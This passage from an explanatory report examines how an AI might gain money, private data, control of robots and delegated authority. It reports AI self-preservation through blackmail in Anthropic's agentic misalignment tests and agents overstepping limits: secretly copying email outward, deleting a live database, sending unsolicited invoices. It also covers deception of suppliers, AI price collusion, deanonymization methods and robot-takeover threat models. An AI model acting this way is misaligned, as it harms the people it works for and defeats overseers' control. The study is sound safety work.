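Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) also reports what some of the models cost to run, which the score doesn't include. Astra cost $810 to run for the year, so it gained about $14,200 after subtracting that cost and its starting money. GPT-6 Sol finished with $14,428 and cost only $104 to run, for a gain of about $13,800. Claude Opus 5.5 finished with $9,235 and cost $476 to run.

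In the simulation, then, these models pass the break-even test easily, but some of the money came from dishonesty. Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged about a fifth less than it really had. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that nobody had charged it for. A human shopkeeper who did this for a year might run out of suppliers or be sued by one.

### Real businesses

AI systems have done worst at finding customers. Real businesses have to do this, whereas a simulated vending machine comes with people walking past it.

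Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) gave each of seven models $300, a computer, a bank account, an email address and 72 hours to make as much money as it could. None of them earned anything from customers. Together they spent about $360 of their cash, and running them cost another $2,800. Almost every model chose to sleep most of the time.

Several models relied on unsolicited email until their email providers cut them off. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 then sent strangers 50 invoices, worth $12,350 in total, for work they had not ordered, because the payment company would email the invoices for it. Bottleneck Labs stopped the run and cancelled all the invoices. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes an earlier 24-hour trial in which GPT 5.6 Sol took over an existing phone app and made legitimate improvements to it. The app gained five users and earned no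 revenue.

The most recent test, which Faisal describes, is Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* from December 2026. Three models each started five businesses, with $1,000 per business. The businesses came with bank accounts, debit cards and websites, but the rules banned unsolicited sales messages. All 15 businesses lost money in the 77 hours they ran.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
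|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $697.91 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Astra came first because it spent little, although it sold nothing. Fable sold printed funeral programmes and energy reports that builders need for permits, but it spent more on advertising than it earned from sales. These losses exclude the cost of running the models.

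The businesses began with $15,000 and lost $2,742 in three days, though few human founders would have made a profit by then either. They still had more than 80% of their money, and a larger starting balance would have made little difference because they lacked customers.

AI-run businesses may not be far from breaking even. About 1.7% of the people who clicked on Fable's advertisements bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical human business. At 4%, with the same average sale, Fable's revenue would have been roughly $1,640, close to the roughly $1,710 it spent.

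### Would a capable AI get rich quickly?

Astra turned $500 into 31 times as much in a simulated year of running a vending machine. If it could reinvest everything and get the same return every year, it would have about $14 billion after five years. But it couldn't profitably invest that much in one vending machine, because only so many people pass it in a day. The AI would have to find new locations, and then new kinds of business, each with its own suppliers and customers.

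Financial markets seem to offer a way around this, since a trader can put a million dollars to work as easily as a thousand. But large orders move prices. A common rule of thumb is that an order moves the price by the share's daily volatility times the square root of the order's share of the day's trading:

price movement ≈ daily volatility × √(order size ÷ daily trading volume)

Suppose an AI correctly predicts that a share will rise by 0.5%. The share typically moves 2% a day, and investors trade $100 million of it daily. An order of $1 million pushes the price up by about 0.2%. If the AI pays that extra on the whole order, it keeps 0.3%, or $3,000. At $6.25 million, the order moves the price by the full 0.5% and the profit is gone. The most profitable order is about $2.8 million and earns around $4,600, so having more money than that doesn't increase the profit from this trade.

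A better AI could find more such opportunities, and the best human traders have become extremely rich this way. But even the Medallion fund, which has one of the best records in investing, has regularly paid out its profits to keep from growing too large for its strategies.

Competition from other AIs would also reduce the returns. When Andon Labs put GPT-6 Sol's vending machine at the same location as machines run by Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, Sol's average balance fell by 27%, from $14,428 to $10,530. Returns from freelance work would probably fall too. If several companies sell models that can do a $200 project for $50 of computing, clients won't keep paying $200 for long.

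AIs could try to avoid this by fixing prices together. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a price agreement in all six of its competitive games. But such agreements can break down. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes one in which GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it.

A capable AI is therefore most likely to get rich quickly while it is well ahead of other AIs. It could find good opportunities before anyone else and use them while prices were still high. A month after a rival caught up, the same skills might earn little more than the AI costs to run.

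Large sums also attract more attention. A few thousand dollars from freelance work might interest only the tax office, but a company with sudden profits in the hundreds of millions has to satisfy banks, auditors and regulators, who could all ask where the money came from. In the United States, anyone who acquires more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares generally has to file a public disclosure. An investor who wants to influence the company must also state the source of the funds and the purpose of the purchase. An AI that bought the shares through its principal's account would need the principal to sign the form.

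## What does access to private data add?

If the shipping firm's AI spent $4 million on servers, the purchase would appear in the accounts. Reading staff email would attract much less attention, because that is part of the AI's job. The firm connected the mailbox so the AI could answer carriers and chase late deliveries, but it also holds salary disputes, a draft merger agreement and a manager's messages to his divorce lawyer.

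### Four uses of private information

Private information can help an AI predict what people and institutions will do. If the shipping AI reads that a carrier has lost its largest customer, it can expect the carrier to accept a lower price. It can also use the mailbox to make its requests more persuasive, since a port official is more likely to agree to a request that addresses her actual worries. If it finds a secret, it can pressure someone to give way by threatening to publish it.

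An AI can also learn how to do things from private information. Companies protect designs, recipes and supplier lists as trade secrets. Experienced staff know much more that they have never written down in full, such as how a sorting machine sounds just before it jams. An AI might find fragments of this knowledge in maintenance logs and engineers' messages.

| Use | Example in the firm's email | What the AI needs besides the data | How long the data stays useful |
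|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | A carrier's money troubles | Permission to make offers | Days to months |
| Persuasion | A port official's worries | A way to reach her | Months to years |
| Pressure | A manager's messages to his lawyer | A target who controls something it wants | Until the secret comes out |
| Know-how | Engineers' notes on a machine | Machines and materials | Until the equipment changes |

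The value of a prediction depends on how much it improves a decision. Suppose a delivery is worth $110,000 to a firm, and the lowest price the carrier will accept is equally likely to be $80,000 or $100,000. The firm's AI can make only one offer. If it offers $100,000, the carrier will accept and the firm gains $10,000. If it offers $80,000, the firm gains $30,000 half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of $15,000. An AI that has learned the carrier's lowest price from an email can offer that price, for an average gain of $20,000.

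value of information = expected result with it − expected result without it = $20,000 − $15,000 = $5,000

If the AI had no authority to make offers, the email would be worth nothing to it.

### How data differs from chips and money

The shipping AI can spend a dollar only once, but it can give the same email to all 10,000 of its copies. Its advantage can shrink, though, if competitors get the same information. If a rival shipper also learns the carrier's lowest price, it can offer slightly more, and the two firms may lose most of the gain by bidding against each other.

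Data also ages at very different speeds. The carrier's lowest price might change next week, while a medical history can stay sensitive for life.

Most email is worthless, and finding the useful part takes work. An office of 1,000 staff who each write 40 emails of 150 words a day produces 6 million words daily. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000, so reading everything would take 50 people. Few firms would hire 50 people to do this, but a firm running 10,000 copies of an AI could easily spare 50. Large amounts of compute therefore make old archives more valuable.

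A leak is hard to undo. A firm could delete notes the AI kept on the firm's own computers, but once a file has reached outside servers, nobody can be sure of finding every copy. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem with public posts, as AI search tools often kept profiles of people, including phone numbers, after the original posts were gone.

### What AI assistants can see

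People ask chatbots about symptoms, debts and marriages, so a chat history can be more revealing than a mailbox. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is more than a million people.

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can also search a user's email, calendar and documents if the user connects them. Microsoft's Copilot can search the files, messages and meetings that an employee has permission to open. Chen and colleagues reviewed ten large social platforms and found that half explicitly use people's posts as material for their AI features.

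An agent on someone's laptop may have access to even more private data. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which a founder closing his company asked an AI agent to email his investors. To do this, the agent searched files that included the company's accounts, board minutes and letters from its lawyer. In one run, GPT-5.5 used this access to help the founder commit fraud by hiding a $35,000 payment to himself. In another, it exposed him by passing facts from his files to the lawyer and, after he told it to stop, warning the investors.

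A single copy of an assistant sees only a small part of this data. A copy that manages a dentist's calendar can't normally open another user's chats. The company that runs the service stores all the conversations, so the bulk data is a starting resource mainly for the company, or for an AI working inside its systems.

### Working out what nobody disclosed

An AI can infer many private facts from ordinary text. In an early test, *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) asked nine language models to guess eight attributes, including age, location, occupation and income, from 520 Reddit profiles. Accuracy reached about 85% on the first guess and 95% within three guesses, at about a hundredth of the cost of human readers. In one example, GPT-4 correctly guessed Melbourne from a mention of waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", a manoeuvre associated with the city. Software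 that strips personal details from text did not prevent these guesses.

The researchers labelled the profiles by hand without knowing the true answers, using web searches for difficult cases, so the 85% measures agreement with careful human readers.

Identifying an anonymous writer is harder than guessing an age. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their real names. They removed the links and other identifying details, then gave an AI agent a summary of each person's posts and access to the web. The agent named the right person in 226 cases (67%) and the wrong one in 25, and usually declined to guess in the rest. Each attempt cost $1 to $4, or about $1.50 to $6 per correct identification.

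People who have published their own names may be less careful than people trying to hide, so the success rate would probably be lower for a typical anonymous account. Lermen and colleagues also tested the agent on 33 scientist interviews that Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. By their own judgement, the agent identified nine of the scientists correctly and two wrongly.

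Having more candidates to search makes people somewhat harder to identify, but less than one might expect. In a separate test, the researchers matched LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts, with the system set so that 90% of its matches were correct. It found 68% of people among 1,000 candidates and 55% among 89,000. If the trend continues, it would find about 27% among 100 million. People who write more are also easier to identify. When the researchers used the films Reddit users discussed to match two sets of each user's posts, they found 3% of users whose sets had one film in common and 48% of those whose sets had ten or more.

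Chen and colleagues built an agent that assembles a profile of a person from public sources, starting with little more than a name and an employer. It took less than ten minutes and $3 per person, and more than 90% of the facts were correct. At that price, the shipping AI's $5 million purchasing limit would pay for about 1.7 million profiles. Data brokers sell some of what public sources lack. In 2023, researchers at Duke University bought records on US military personnel for as little as 12 cents each.

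Money and compute can therefore replace a lot of private data if the facts have left traces somewhere. They are much less useful for finding out what directors agreed in a closed meeting.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* study (June 2025) is the best-known test of what models do with a secret. According to *Good Models, Bad Choices*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the researchers gave 16 models access to email at a fictional company and the goal of promoting American industrial competitiveness. The emails revealed that the company was adopting a more global strategy and would immediately replace the AI, and that Kyle, the executive in charge, was having an affair.

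All 16 models blackmailed Kyle at least some of the time. A response counted as blackmail only if another model judged it to be blackmail and a text search confirmed that the email contained a threat and had the right address. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96% of runs, according to Fortune (2025). DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest published rate among leading models, at 79%.

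The models found two things in the mailbox, a secret they could use and a warning that they would soon be replaced. *Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters*, an April 2026 rerun on seven small models, varied the circumstances to see which mattered. Google's Gemma 3 12B blackmailed Kyle in 28% of runs when it faced both a conflict with its goal and imminent replacement. The rate fell to 1% with only the threat of replacement and to zero with only the conflict. In 90% of the conflict-only runs, the model's reasoning still mentioned using the affair as leverage, so knowing the secret was not enough to make the model use it.

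Gemma's rate also depended on its instructions. Three extra lines telling it to use all available information, including personal information, raised the rate from 28% to 61%. An instruction not to endanger people cut the rate to 15%.

### How realistic was the test?

Critics argued that the researchers had left the models little choice. Messages in the scenario said that other decision-makers were unavailable and would not change their minds, and the instructions told the model to consider what its situation meant for its ability to pursue its goals. Internet Governance Project's *Did an AI Application Really Bully a Human* (2026) argues more broadly that signs of independent behaviour in such experiments disappear once one examines the instructions and training behind them.

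One critic rewrote the scenario as an ordinary switch to another company's model. Claude Opus 4 then blackmailed someone in only 1 of 30 runs, though it often leaked the affair to other employees or invented technical problems with the switch. In one version, deleting the instruction to consider its situation removed this behaviour from all ten runs, but deleting it from Anthropic's original scenario did not stop the blackmail.

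A member of Anthropic's alignment team, quoted by Willison (2026), said the exercise was meant to give policymakers a vivid example of the risk. The rates are therefore good evidence that models can behave this way under pressure, but not of how often they would in a normal office. But Mowshowitz argues in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment* that an AI which suspects a test and misbehaves anyway is more worrying than one that was fooled.

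*AIs will be used in unhinged configurations* points out that real deployments can also be strange. In October 2026, an OpenAI research model in training was writing a document about health and fitness when its software condensed the work so far into a summary, a routine step to save space. The summary was accurate, but the model then looked for a script about vehicle costs that nobody had mentioned. It then prepared scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an outside address. KIberblick's *Agent baut nach Compaction heimliche Mail-Kopie* (2026) reports that the scripts never ran and that OpenAI's automatic monitoring caught them.

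### Later models

*From 8B to Frontier*, published in May 2026, repeated the blackmail test on 22 models and found a wide gap between developers.

| Developer | 2025 study | 2026 rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4: 96% | Claude Opus 4.7: 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1: 80% | GPT-5.5: 0% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 95% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 95% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1: 79% | DeepSeek V4 Pro: 99% |

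The rerun found a blackmail rate of 91% for GPT-4.1, compared with 80% in the original, so differences of about ten points may mean little. It also tested whether models would leak confidential documents. The small model Qwen 2.5 7B never blackmailed anyone but leaked documents in 49% of runs, so a low blackmail rate doesn't show that a model will keep documents confidential.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. The company thinks earlier models did so because their safety training consisted mostly of ordinary chats, so in the unfamiliar role of an agent they fell back on patterns from the text they were first trained on, which includes many stories about dangerous AI.

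The zeros warrant caution for two reasons. First, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) explain that Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to the test. Its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in very different situations it still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5, which did not have that training. Second, the newest models may recognise the scenario as a test, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 explicitly did in the 2026 rerun.

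### Is private data decisive?

Blackmail is a risky way to gain power because a threat usually reveals who is making it. In 2019 Jeff Bezos published emails from the publisher of the *National Enquirer* that he described as blackmail. An AI would be in a weaker position than a publisher. In Anthropic's study, Kyle, the fictional executive, could have forwarded the AI's email to his security team, who could have switched the AI off that afternoon. The study counted the threats models sent, but no real executive had to decide whether to give in, so it doesn't measure how much power a secret gives an AI.

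Lynch and colleagues describe a real case in which a volunteer software maintainer rejected an AI agent's code, and the agent published a personal attack on him to change his mind. The incident became a well-known warning about AI agents.

Selling secrets carries a similar risk. When three people offered Coca-Cola's trade secrets to Pepsi in 2006, Pepsi told Coca-Cola, and the FBI arrested the three.

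Institutions can also survive having their secrets published. Hackers released a large amount of Sony Pictures' internal email in 2014. The head of the studio lost her job, but Sony kept making films. The law firm Mossack Fonseca closed after the Panama Papers leak of 2016, but confidentiality was a large part of the service it sold.

Even a state with extensive files on its people and the power to act on them can fall. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 full-time staff and more than 100 kilometres of files in a country of 16 million people. A language model could have read those files far faster than the staff did, but the Stasi already knew a great deal about the protesters in 1989 and still could not keep the government in power.

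Data about a few key people may be worth much more than bulk data. If a nine-member board is split 5 to 4 over whether to keep an AI, knowing what would change one director's mind is more useful than a million customer profiles. That knowledge is also harder to buy or infer. The director may have discussed her doubts only in private messages, so access to the right mailbox could matter a great deal.

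Using such information to pressure a director would still be dangerous for the AI, since she would have to explain a sudden change of vote to eight colleagues. Using it to predict what directors will do is safer. The most useful email in Anthropic's scenario may have been the one about the replacement rather than the one about the affair. An AI that read about its replacement a month in advance could argue openly to stay, already knowing each director's objections.

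## How many robots, automated factories and drones could an AI direct?

Compute, money and data affect the physical world only through people or machines. The shipping firm's AI already directs 2,000 warehouse robots. Factories, roads and homes contain many millions of other machines, and an AI that could direct a large share of them would depend much less on people for physical work.

### The machines in use

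Industrial robots are the best-counted type. Most are jointed arms that weld, paint, lift or assemble. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* put the number in use at 5 million in 2025, up from 4.66 million in 2024 (The Robot Report, 2025). Factories installed more than 600,000 in 2025, 354,000 of them in China. China had 2,027,000 in 2024, according to China Daily, or 43% of the world's total. The totals are estimates because the federation assumes that each robot is used for 12 years.

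Even 5 million is small next to the possible supply of AI workers, which the crude estimate puts at 50 million at OpenAI alone. It is also small next to the human workforce. Factories worldwide have 152 robots per 10,000 employees, or about one for every 66 people. South Korea has the highest ratio, with 1,066 per 10,000, or about one for every nine people.

Service robots work outside manufacturing, in places such as warehouses, hotels and hospitals. Suppliers shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, including 117,500 for transport and logistics, according to a federation release in LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). The total is higher because this figure covers only the 238 suppliers in the federation's sample. Suppliers also sold 34.2 million consumer robots, mostly household machines.

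Amazon has by far the largest fleet of robots under one owner. In October 2026 the head of its robotics business said it had more than a million. Most of them carry things, and only a few thousand are arms that can pick up a product or a package, according to *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (虎嗅网 [Huxiu], 2026).

Robotaxi fleets are much smaller. Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent, had about 4,000 vehicles in 14 cities in November 2026, according to the investor research site Sacra. Chinese companies run thousands more.

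Counts of humanoid robots vary widely. The federation counted 7,000 sold worldwide in 2025, according to Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026). For the first half of 2026, the research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000, according to Gasgoo (2026), while ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists counts of 19,100, more than 22,000 and more than 30,000. The head of a Chinese industry body gave a figure of more than 40,000 for China alone, according to *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026).

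Different definitions may explain some of the gap. The federation's count of 7,000 includes only robots taller than 140 centimetres, so it excludes Unitree's G1, a popular Chinese model about 130 centimetres tall.

Drones are the hardest machines to count because so many are weapons. Ukrainian officials said their country made about 2.2 million in 2024 and planned to buy 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025. Vladimir Putin said Russian forces received more than 1.5 million in 2024. Both governments had reasons to exaggerate. Civilian drones are easier to count where owners must register them. China had about 2.2 million registered drones at the end of 2024, and the US has about 800,000.

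There is no reliable count of factories that can run without staff. The Japanese robot maker Fanuc has had such a factory since 2001, where robots build other robots and can work unsupervised for up to 30 days. The phone maker Xiaomi says its factory near Beijing can run around the clock with no production workers. Both factories still need engineers and deliveries of parts by truck.

| Machines | Number | Year | What the number counts | Source |
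|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots | 4.66 million | 2024 | In use | The Robot Report |
| Industrial robots | 5 million | 2025 | In use | International Federation of Robotics |
| Industrial robots in China | 2.03 million | 2024 | In use | China Daily |
| Professional service robots | Almost 250,000 | 2025 | Shipped | LiveNews.co.nz |
| Consumer robots | 34.2 million | 2025 | Sold | LiveNews.co.nz |
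| Amazon's robots | Over 1 million | October 2026 | Owned | 虎嗅网 |
| Waymo's robotaxis | About 4,000 | November 2026 | In service | Sacra |
| Full-size humanoids | About 7,000 | 2025 | Sold | Reuters |
| Humanoids of all sizes | 19,100 to over 40,000 | First half of 2026 | Shipped | ChinaTechNews, 廖 |
| Civilian drones in China | About 2.2 million | End of 2024 | Registered | Chinese aviation regulator |
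| Ukrainian military drones | About 2.2 million | 2024 | Made | Ukrainian officials |
| Russian military drones | Over 1.5 million | 2024 | Received by the army | Vladimir Putin |
| Factories able to run without staff | Unknown | | | |

These rows shouldn't be added together, because some count machines in use and others count a year's sales. The military figures are an especially poor guide to how many drones are available at one time, because most small attack drones fly only one mission. Ukraine's 2.2 million a year comes to about 6,000 a day, so an army that kept a month's supply would have only about 180,000 on hand.

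### Which machines could an AI actually use?

The International Federation of Robotics uses an international standard that defines an industrial robot as "reprogrammable" and "multipurpose". An engineer could give new movements to an arm that welds car doors, for example, but the arm has a welding torch instead of a hand, can't leave its safety cage, and works only on doors that a conveyor brings to exactly the right place. It may have no connection outside the factory, and anyone standing nearby can press the emergency stop.

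An AI that took over the arm could therefore weld badly or stop welding. That might cost the carmaker a lot of money, but it would help the AI very little with anything else.

The same five questions apply to every machine: is it on a network, can somebody change its software remotely, how many tasks can it do, how long can it run before a person has to attend to it, and who can switch it off? The answers below are rough because machines of the same type differ a lot from model to model.

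| Machine | Network | Remote software changes | Tasks | Time without human care | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welding arm in a cage | Often the factory's own only | Rare | One, until someone refits it | Months | Anyone nearby |
| Warehouse carrier | Constant | Yes, by the operator | Moving shelves or carts | Days to weeks | Operator, floor staff |
| Robotaxi | Near constant | Yes, by the operator | Carrying people and goods | About a day | Operator, regulators |
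| Humanoid | Usually | Usually, by the maker | Many in principle, few reliably | A few hours | Owner, often the maker |
| Small attack drone | Radio or cable link in flight | Mostly before take-off | Scouting, or one strike | Under an hour | Pilot, enemy jamming |
| Robot vacuum | Home wifi | Yes, by the maker | Cleaning floors | Days to weeks | Anyone at home |

The most numerous machines are among the least useful. Robot vacuums pass the first two tests easily, but even 34 million of them couldn't carry a box upstairs. Humanoid robots could do a great variety of work, but their batteries typically last a few hours.

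Networked machines are easier for an AI to direct, but they are also easier for the owner to stop. In December 2025 Waymo recalled more than 3,000 robotaxis because some had driven past stopped school buses, and it fixed them with a remote software update. In October 2023 California suspended the permits of a rival, Cruise, after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian. Within days Cruise halted all its driverless cars across the United States, so an AI directing the fleet would have lost all of it.

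Many machines also need human help that goes unnoticed on a normal day. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights all over the city. Waymo's cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but some first sent a request for confirmation to a remote worker. So many requests arrived at once that replies were slow, cars blocked junctions, and Waymo suspended the service.

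Maintenance is a steadier need. Amazon reported in 2025 that its newest kind of warehouse, in Shreveport, Louisiana, needs 30% more staff in reliability, maintenance and engineering. If the shipping firm's AI lost the technicians who maintain its 2,000 robots, the fleet would keep running at first but shrink each week as wheels wore out and batteries failed.

### RAND's warning: "a software update away"

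An AI could direct far more machines than its principal owns if it could gain access to other people's. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the US research organisation RAND, argues that this could become a danger to national security and warns that millions of robots may one day be "a software update away" from serving an adversary.

Robots run on software, which attackers can hack. The harm an attacker can do with a hacked robot depends on what its body can do, and companies are now trying to sell robots that can walk anywhere and handle almost anything. AI systems may also become able to find weaknesses in many machines at once and then direct all of them intelligently. If large numbers of capable robots share a weakness, an attacker who finds it could gain a physical workforce inside another country without shipping any machines there. The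 attacker could be a criminal group, a state or an AI acting on its own.

Vermeer and colleagues present this as a possibility and expect the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings. They worry most about machines that combine mobility, skilled hands and enough onboard computing to run AGI, meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. A robot that carries its own AI could keep working after somebody cut its connection.

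They recommend designing robots for particular jobs, with only the hardware and software each job requires. A hacked Roomba can do much less harm than a hacked humanoid. A gardening robot doesn't need to move fast, and a robot that never picks anything up doesn't need hands. They also propose a ban on AGI in the software that controls mobile robots, remote shutdown for malfunctioning machines, and a rule that robots may receive updates only while parked at an authorised charging station and connected by wire.

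According to the paper, these measures have drawbacks. Buyers want humanoids because they can do many jobs, but that versatility also makes them dangerous. A company could obey the wording of a ban while defeating its purpose, and inspectors would struggle to check millions of machines.

The security measures are also much better at keeping out strangers than at restraining an AI that already has permission. The paper would allow encrypted wireless control by authorised humans. If the shipping firm has given its AI access to that channel, the robots will accept every command it sends as legitimate, and only the limits on speed, strength and equipment will still help.

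### Would one attack reach millions of robots?

The world's robots come from many makers, which use different programming languages, networks and security systems, so an AI could not direct them all through a single system. An attacker who gets into one company's update system gains no access to another company's robots, and many older robot arms cannot be updated remotely.

A calculation shows how much it helps to have several makers. Suppose an attacker has a 20% chance of getting into any one maker's update system. If a single maker supplied every robot, the attacker would have a 20% chance of reaching all of them. Now suppose that ten makers each supply a tenth of the robots, and that getting into one maker's system doesn't make the attacker more likely to get into another's.

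chance of reaching every robot = 0.2^10 ≈ 1 in 10 million

chance of reaching at least one maker's robots = 1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89%

In both cases, the attacker would reach 20% of the robots on average. Variety therefore makes a total takeover extremely unlikely but a smaller one more likely.

The calculation fails if different makers use the same component. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. They came from many manufacturers and belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks, but all ran the same security program. Robots could have a similar weak point in a shared operating system or a popular AI model.

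The CrowdStrike failure only stopped computers, though, which is far easier than making them do something useful. To put a hijacked robot arm to work, an attacker needs to know what tool it holds, what is in front of it and what it must pass to the next machine on the line. A capable AI might learn all this from cameras and manuals, but it would have to do so separately at thousands of factories. RAND's argument is therefore stronger for sabotage than for gaining a lasting workforce.

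The objection is weakest where one company makes or runs most of the machines. AgiBot and Unitree together have about three-quarters of the humanoid market, according to ChinaTechNews. Unitree had made around 18,000 two-legged humanoids by August 2026, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026). In September 2025, security researchers published a flaw in several Unitree models that could have let one compromised robot infect others nearby. Vermeer and colleagues worry about this kind of concentration, particularly if Chinese companies come to supply most of the robots in the United States.

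The world's industrial robots are probably safe from any single attack. Humanoids are more exposed, but only tens of thousands exist so far, and many aren't doing useful work yet.

### How much control does AI already have?

An AI can direct a robot without controlling every movement. A walking robot has to adjust its motors hundreds of times a second, while a large language model may need a second or more to give an instruction. Engineers therefore usually divide the work. One system, which can be an AI, chooses a task such as collecting a shelf, another plans the movements, and fast control software runs the motors.

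Amazon's DeepFleet model, introduced in 2025, coordinates robots across more than 300 sites, and Amazon expected it to cut their travel time by 10%. DeepFleet only manages the robots' traffic and can't put them to other uses. Amazon is also giving more general AI a role. Reuters' *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push* (2026) describes a mobile robot that responds to conversational prompts. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025) describes another system, Project Eluna, that advises the people who run a warehouse.

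Picking things up is harder for robots than moving them. Amazon's Vulcan arm takes items out of crowded fabric shelves. In the first three months of 2025, it succeeded in 4,690 of 5,157 attempts, or 90.9%, according to 虎嗅网. But for about 19% of requests, the software couldn't find a workable plan, so the job went to a person without an attempt. Overall, Vulcan completed roughly 73% of requests. Each failure can send a whole shelf on an extra trip to a human worker.

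Companies also sometimes abandon new robots within months. Amazon announced Blue Jay, a system of several coordinated robot arms, in October 2025 and had stopped using it by February 2026. Amazon still expected to more than double its number of robot arms in 2026.

Humanoids are at an earlier stage. Most current uses are specialised, often with a human operating the robot remotely, according to the federation's September 2026 release. Its secretary general told Reuters that research institutions and companies seeking training data had bought many of the 2025 machines, and that carmakers were testing them in ones, twos and sometimes dozens. According to a sponsored article in The Robot Report, six AgiBot robots completed 1,730 tasks during a 24-hour trial in a Shanghai convenience store, or about one task every five minutes per robot.

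General-purpose language models have less experience controlling robots. In late 2025 Andon Labs, the company behind the vending machine tests, had them direct a robot vacuum through simple office errands such as delivering butter. The best model completed 40% of the tasks, compared with 95% for people. Models have improved a lot since then, so the gap is probably smaller now.

AI has its most complete control over machines in driving. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, Waymo's cars covered about 6 million miles a week without a driver in November 2026, or roughly 1,500 miles per car. The system that drives them has learned only to drive. A different AI could still use the fleet by booking rides through the app, as any customer can, and would need only a payment account.

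Military drones have some autonomy too. When jamming cuts the link between a Ukrainian drone and its pilot, software on some models can follow the chosen target for the last few hundred metres. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the think tank CSIS, wrote in 2025 that such guidance could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. A person still chose the target, and each pilot usually flew one drone at a time. So a country with a million drones and 20,000 pilots can fly about 20,000 drones at once, a limit that would disappear if software handled the whole flight.

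## How much do credentials and delegated authority add?

Much of the shipping AI's reach comes from directing machines it doesn't own, much as a robotaxi passenger can direct a car without owning it or knowing how to drive. The AI's 2,000 robots stay in the warehouse, and the ships, lorries and cranes that move the freight belong to the carriers. The carriers follow the AI's instructions because the firm has given it the right to instruct them.

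Suppose the carriers move 400 containers a day for the firm, each holding $50,000 of goods. The AI then directs $20 million of goods a day, or $600 million a month, although its purchasing limit is only $5 million. The AI can't sell the goods, so a dollar of directed freight is worth less to it than a dollar it can spend. But it can decide which customers wait, so it could cause a hospital to run out of dialysis supplies without owning any of the goods.

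Thieves who can pass as a trusted institution can steal large sums. In February 2016, hackers who had broken into the computers of Bangladesh's central bank sent the Federal Reserve Bank of New York 35 payment requests in the central bank's name, totaling $951 million. The New York Fed paid out $101 million.

### Three layers of authority

There are three kinds of permission to act. A technical credential, such as an account, a key or administrator rights, makes a computer accept a command. Formal authority is a right under law, contract or company rules to sign, prescribe, purchase or command. Informal deference is people's habit of following advice without checking it, when no rule requires it.

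| Layer | In the shipping firm | Who grants it | Where it leaves a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical credential | Login to the carriers' booking systems | IT staff | Access logs |
| Formal authority | Right to instruct carriers | Managers, through contracts | Contracts and company policy |
| Informal deference | Dispatchers who stop reading the AI's route changes | Nobody in particular | Usually nowhere |

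An AI can have the credentials to do something without the authority to do it. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted an investor's live database after he had told it to change nothing without permission.

Outsiders often can't see where formal authority ends. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline had never let the chatbot set fare rules, but in 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered it to compensate him.

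Deference can do great harm without either of the other layers. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran post offices, many of them because accounting software called Horizon showed shortfalls that did not exist. Horizon had no power to accuse anybody, but managers, prosecutors and courts believed its figures.

### What companies let their agents do

Much of the survey evidence on credentials comes from companies that sell security products. In a 2025 survey by one of them, SailPoint, 82% of organisations said they already used AI agents, but only 44% had policies for securing them. Agents had taken unintended actions at 80% of the companies. At 39%, agents had reached systems they weren't supposed to use, and at 23% somebody had tricked an agent into revealing credentials. These are the impressions of IT staff, and an "unintended action" could be trivial.

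A 2023 Microsoft audit of cloud accounts in general, rather than AI agents, found that the accounts used only about 1% of the permissions they held. Companies tend to grant access generously because a missing permission stops work immediately, while an unnecessary one causes no trouble until somebody misuses it. An AI agent that runs under an employee's account also gets the permissions the employee never uses.

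Companies know much less about how much their employees defer to an agent than about which credentials it holds. A security team can list every account the agent has, but it can't easily find out how many employees have stopped reading what the agent sends them.

### Prescribing in Utah

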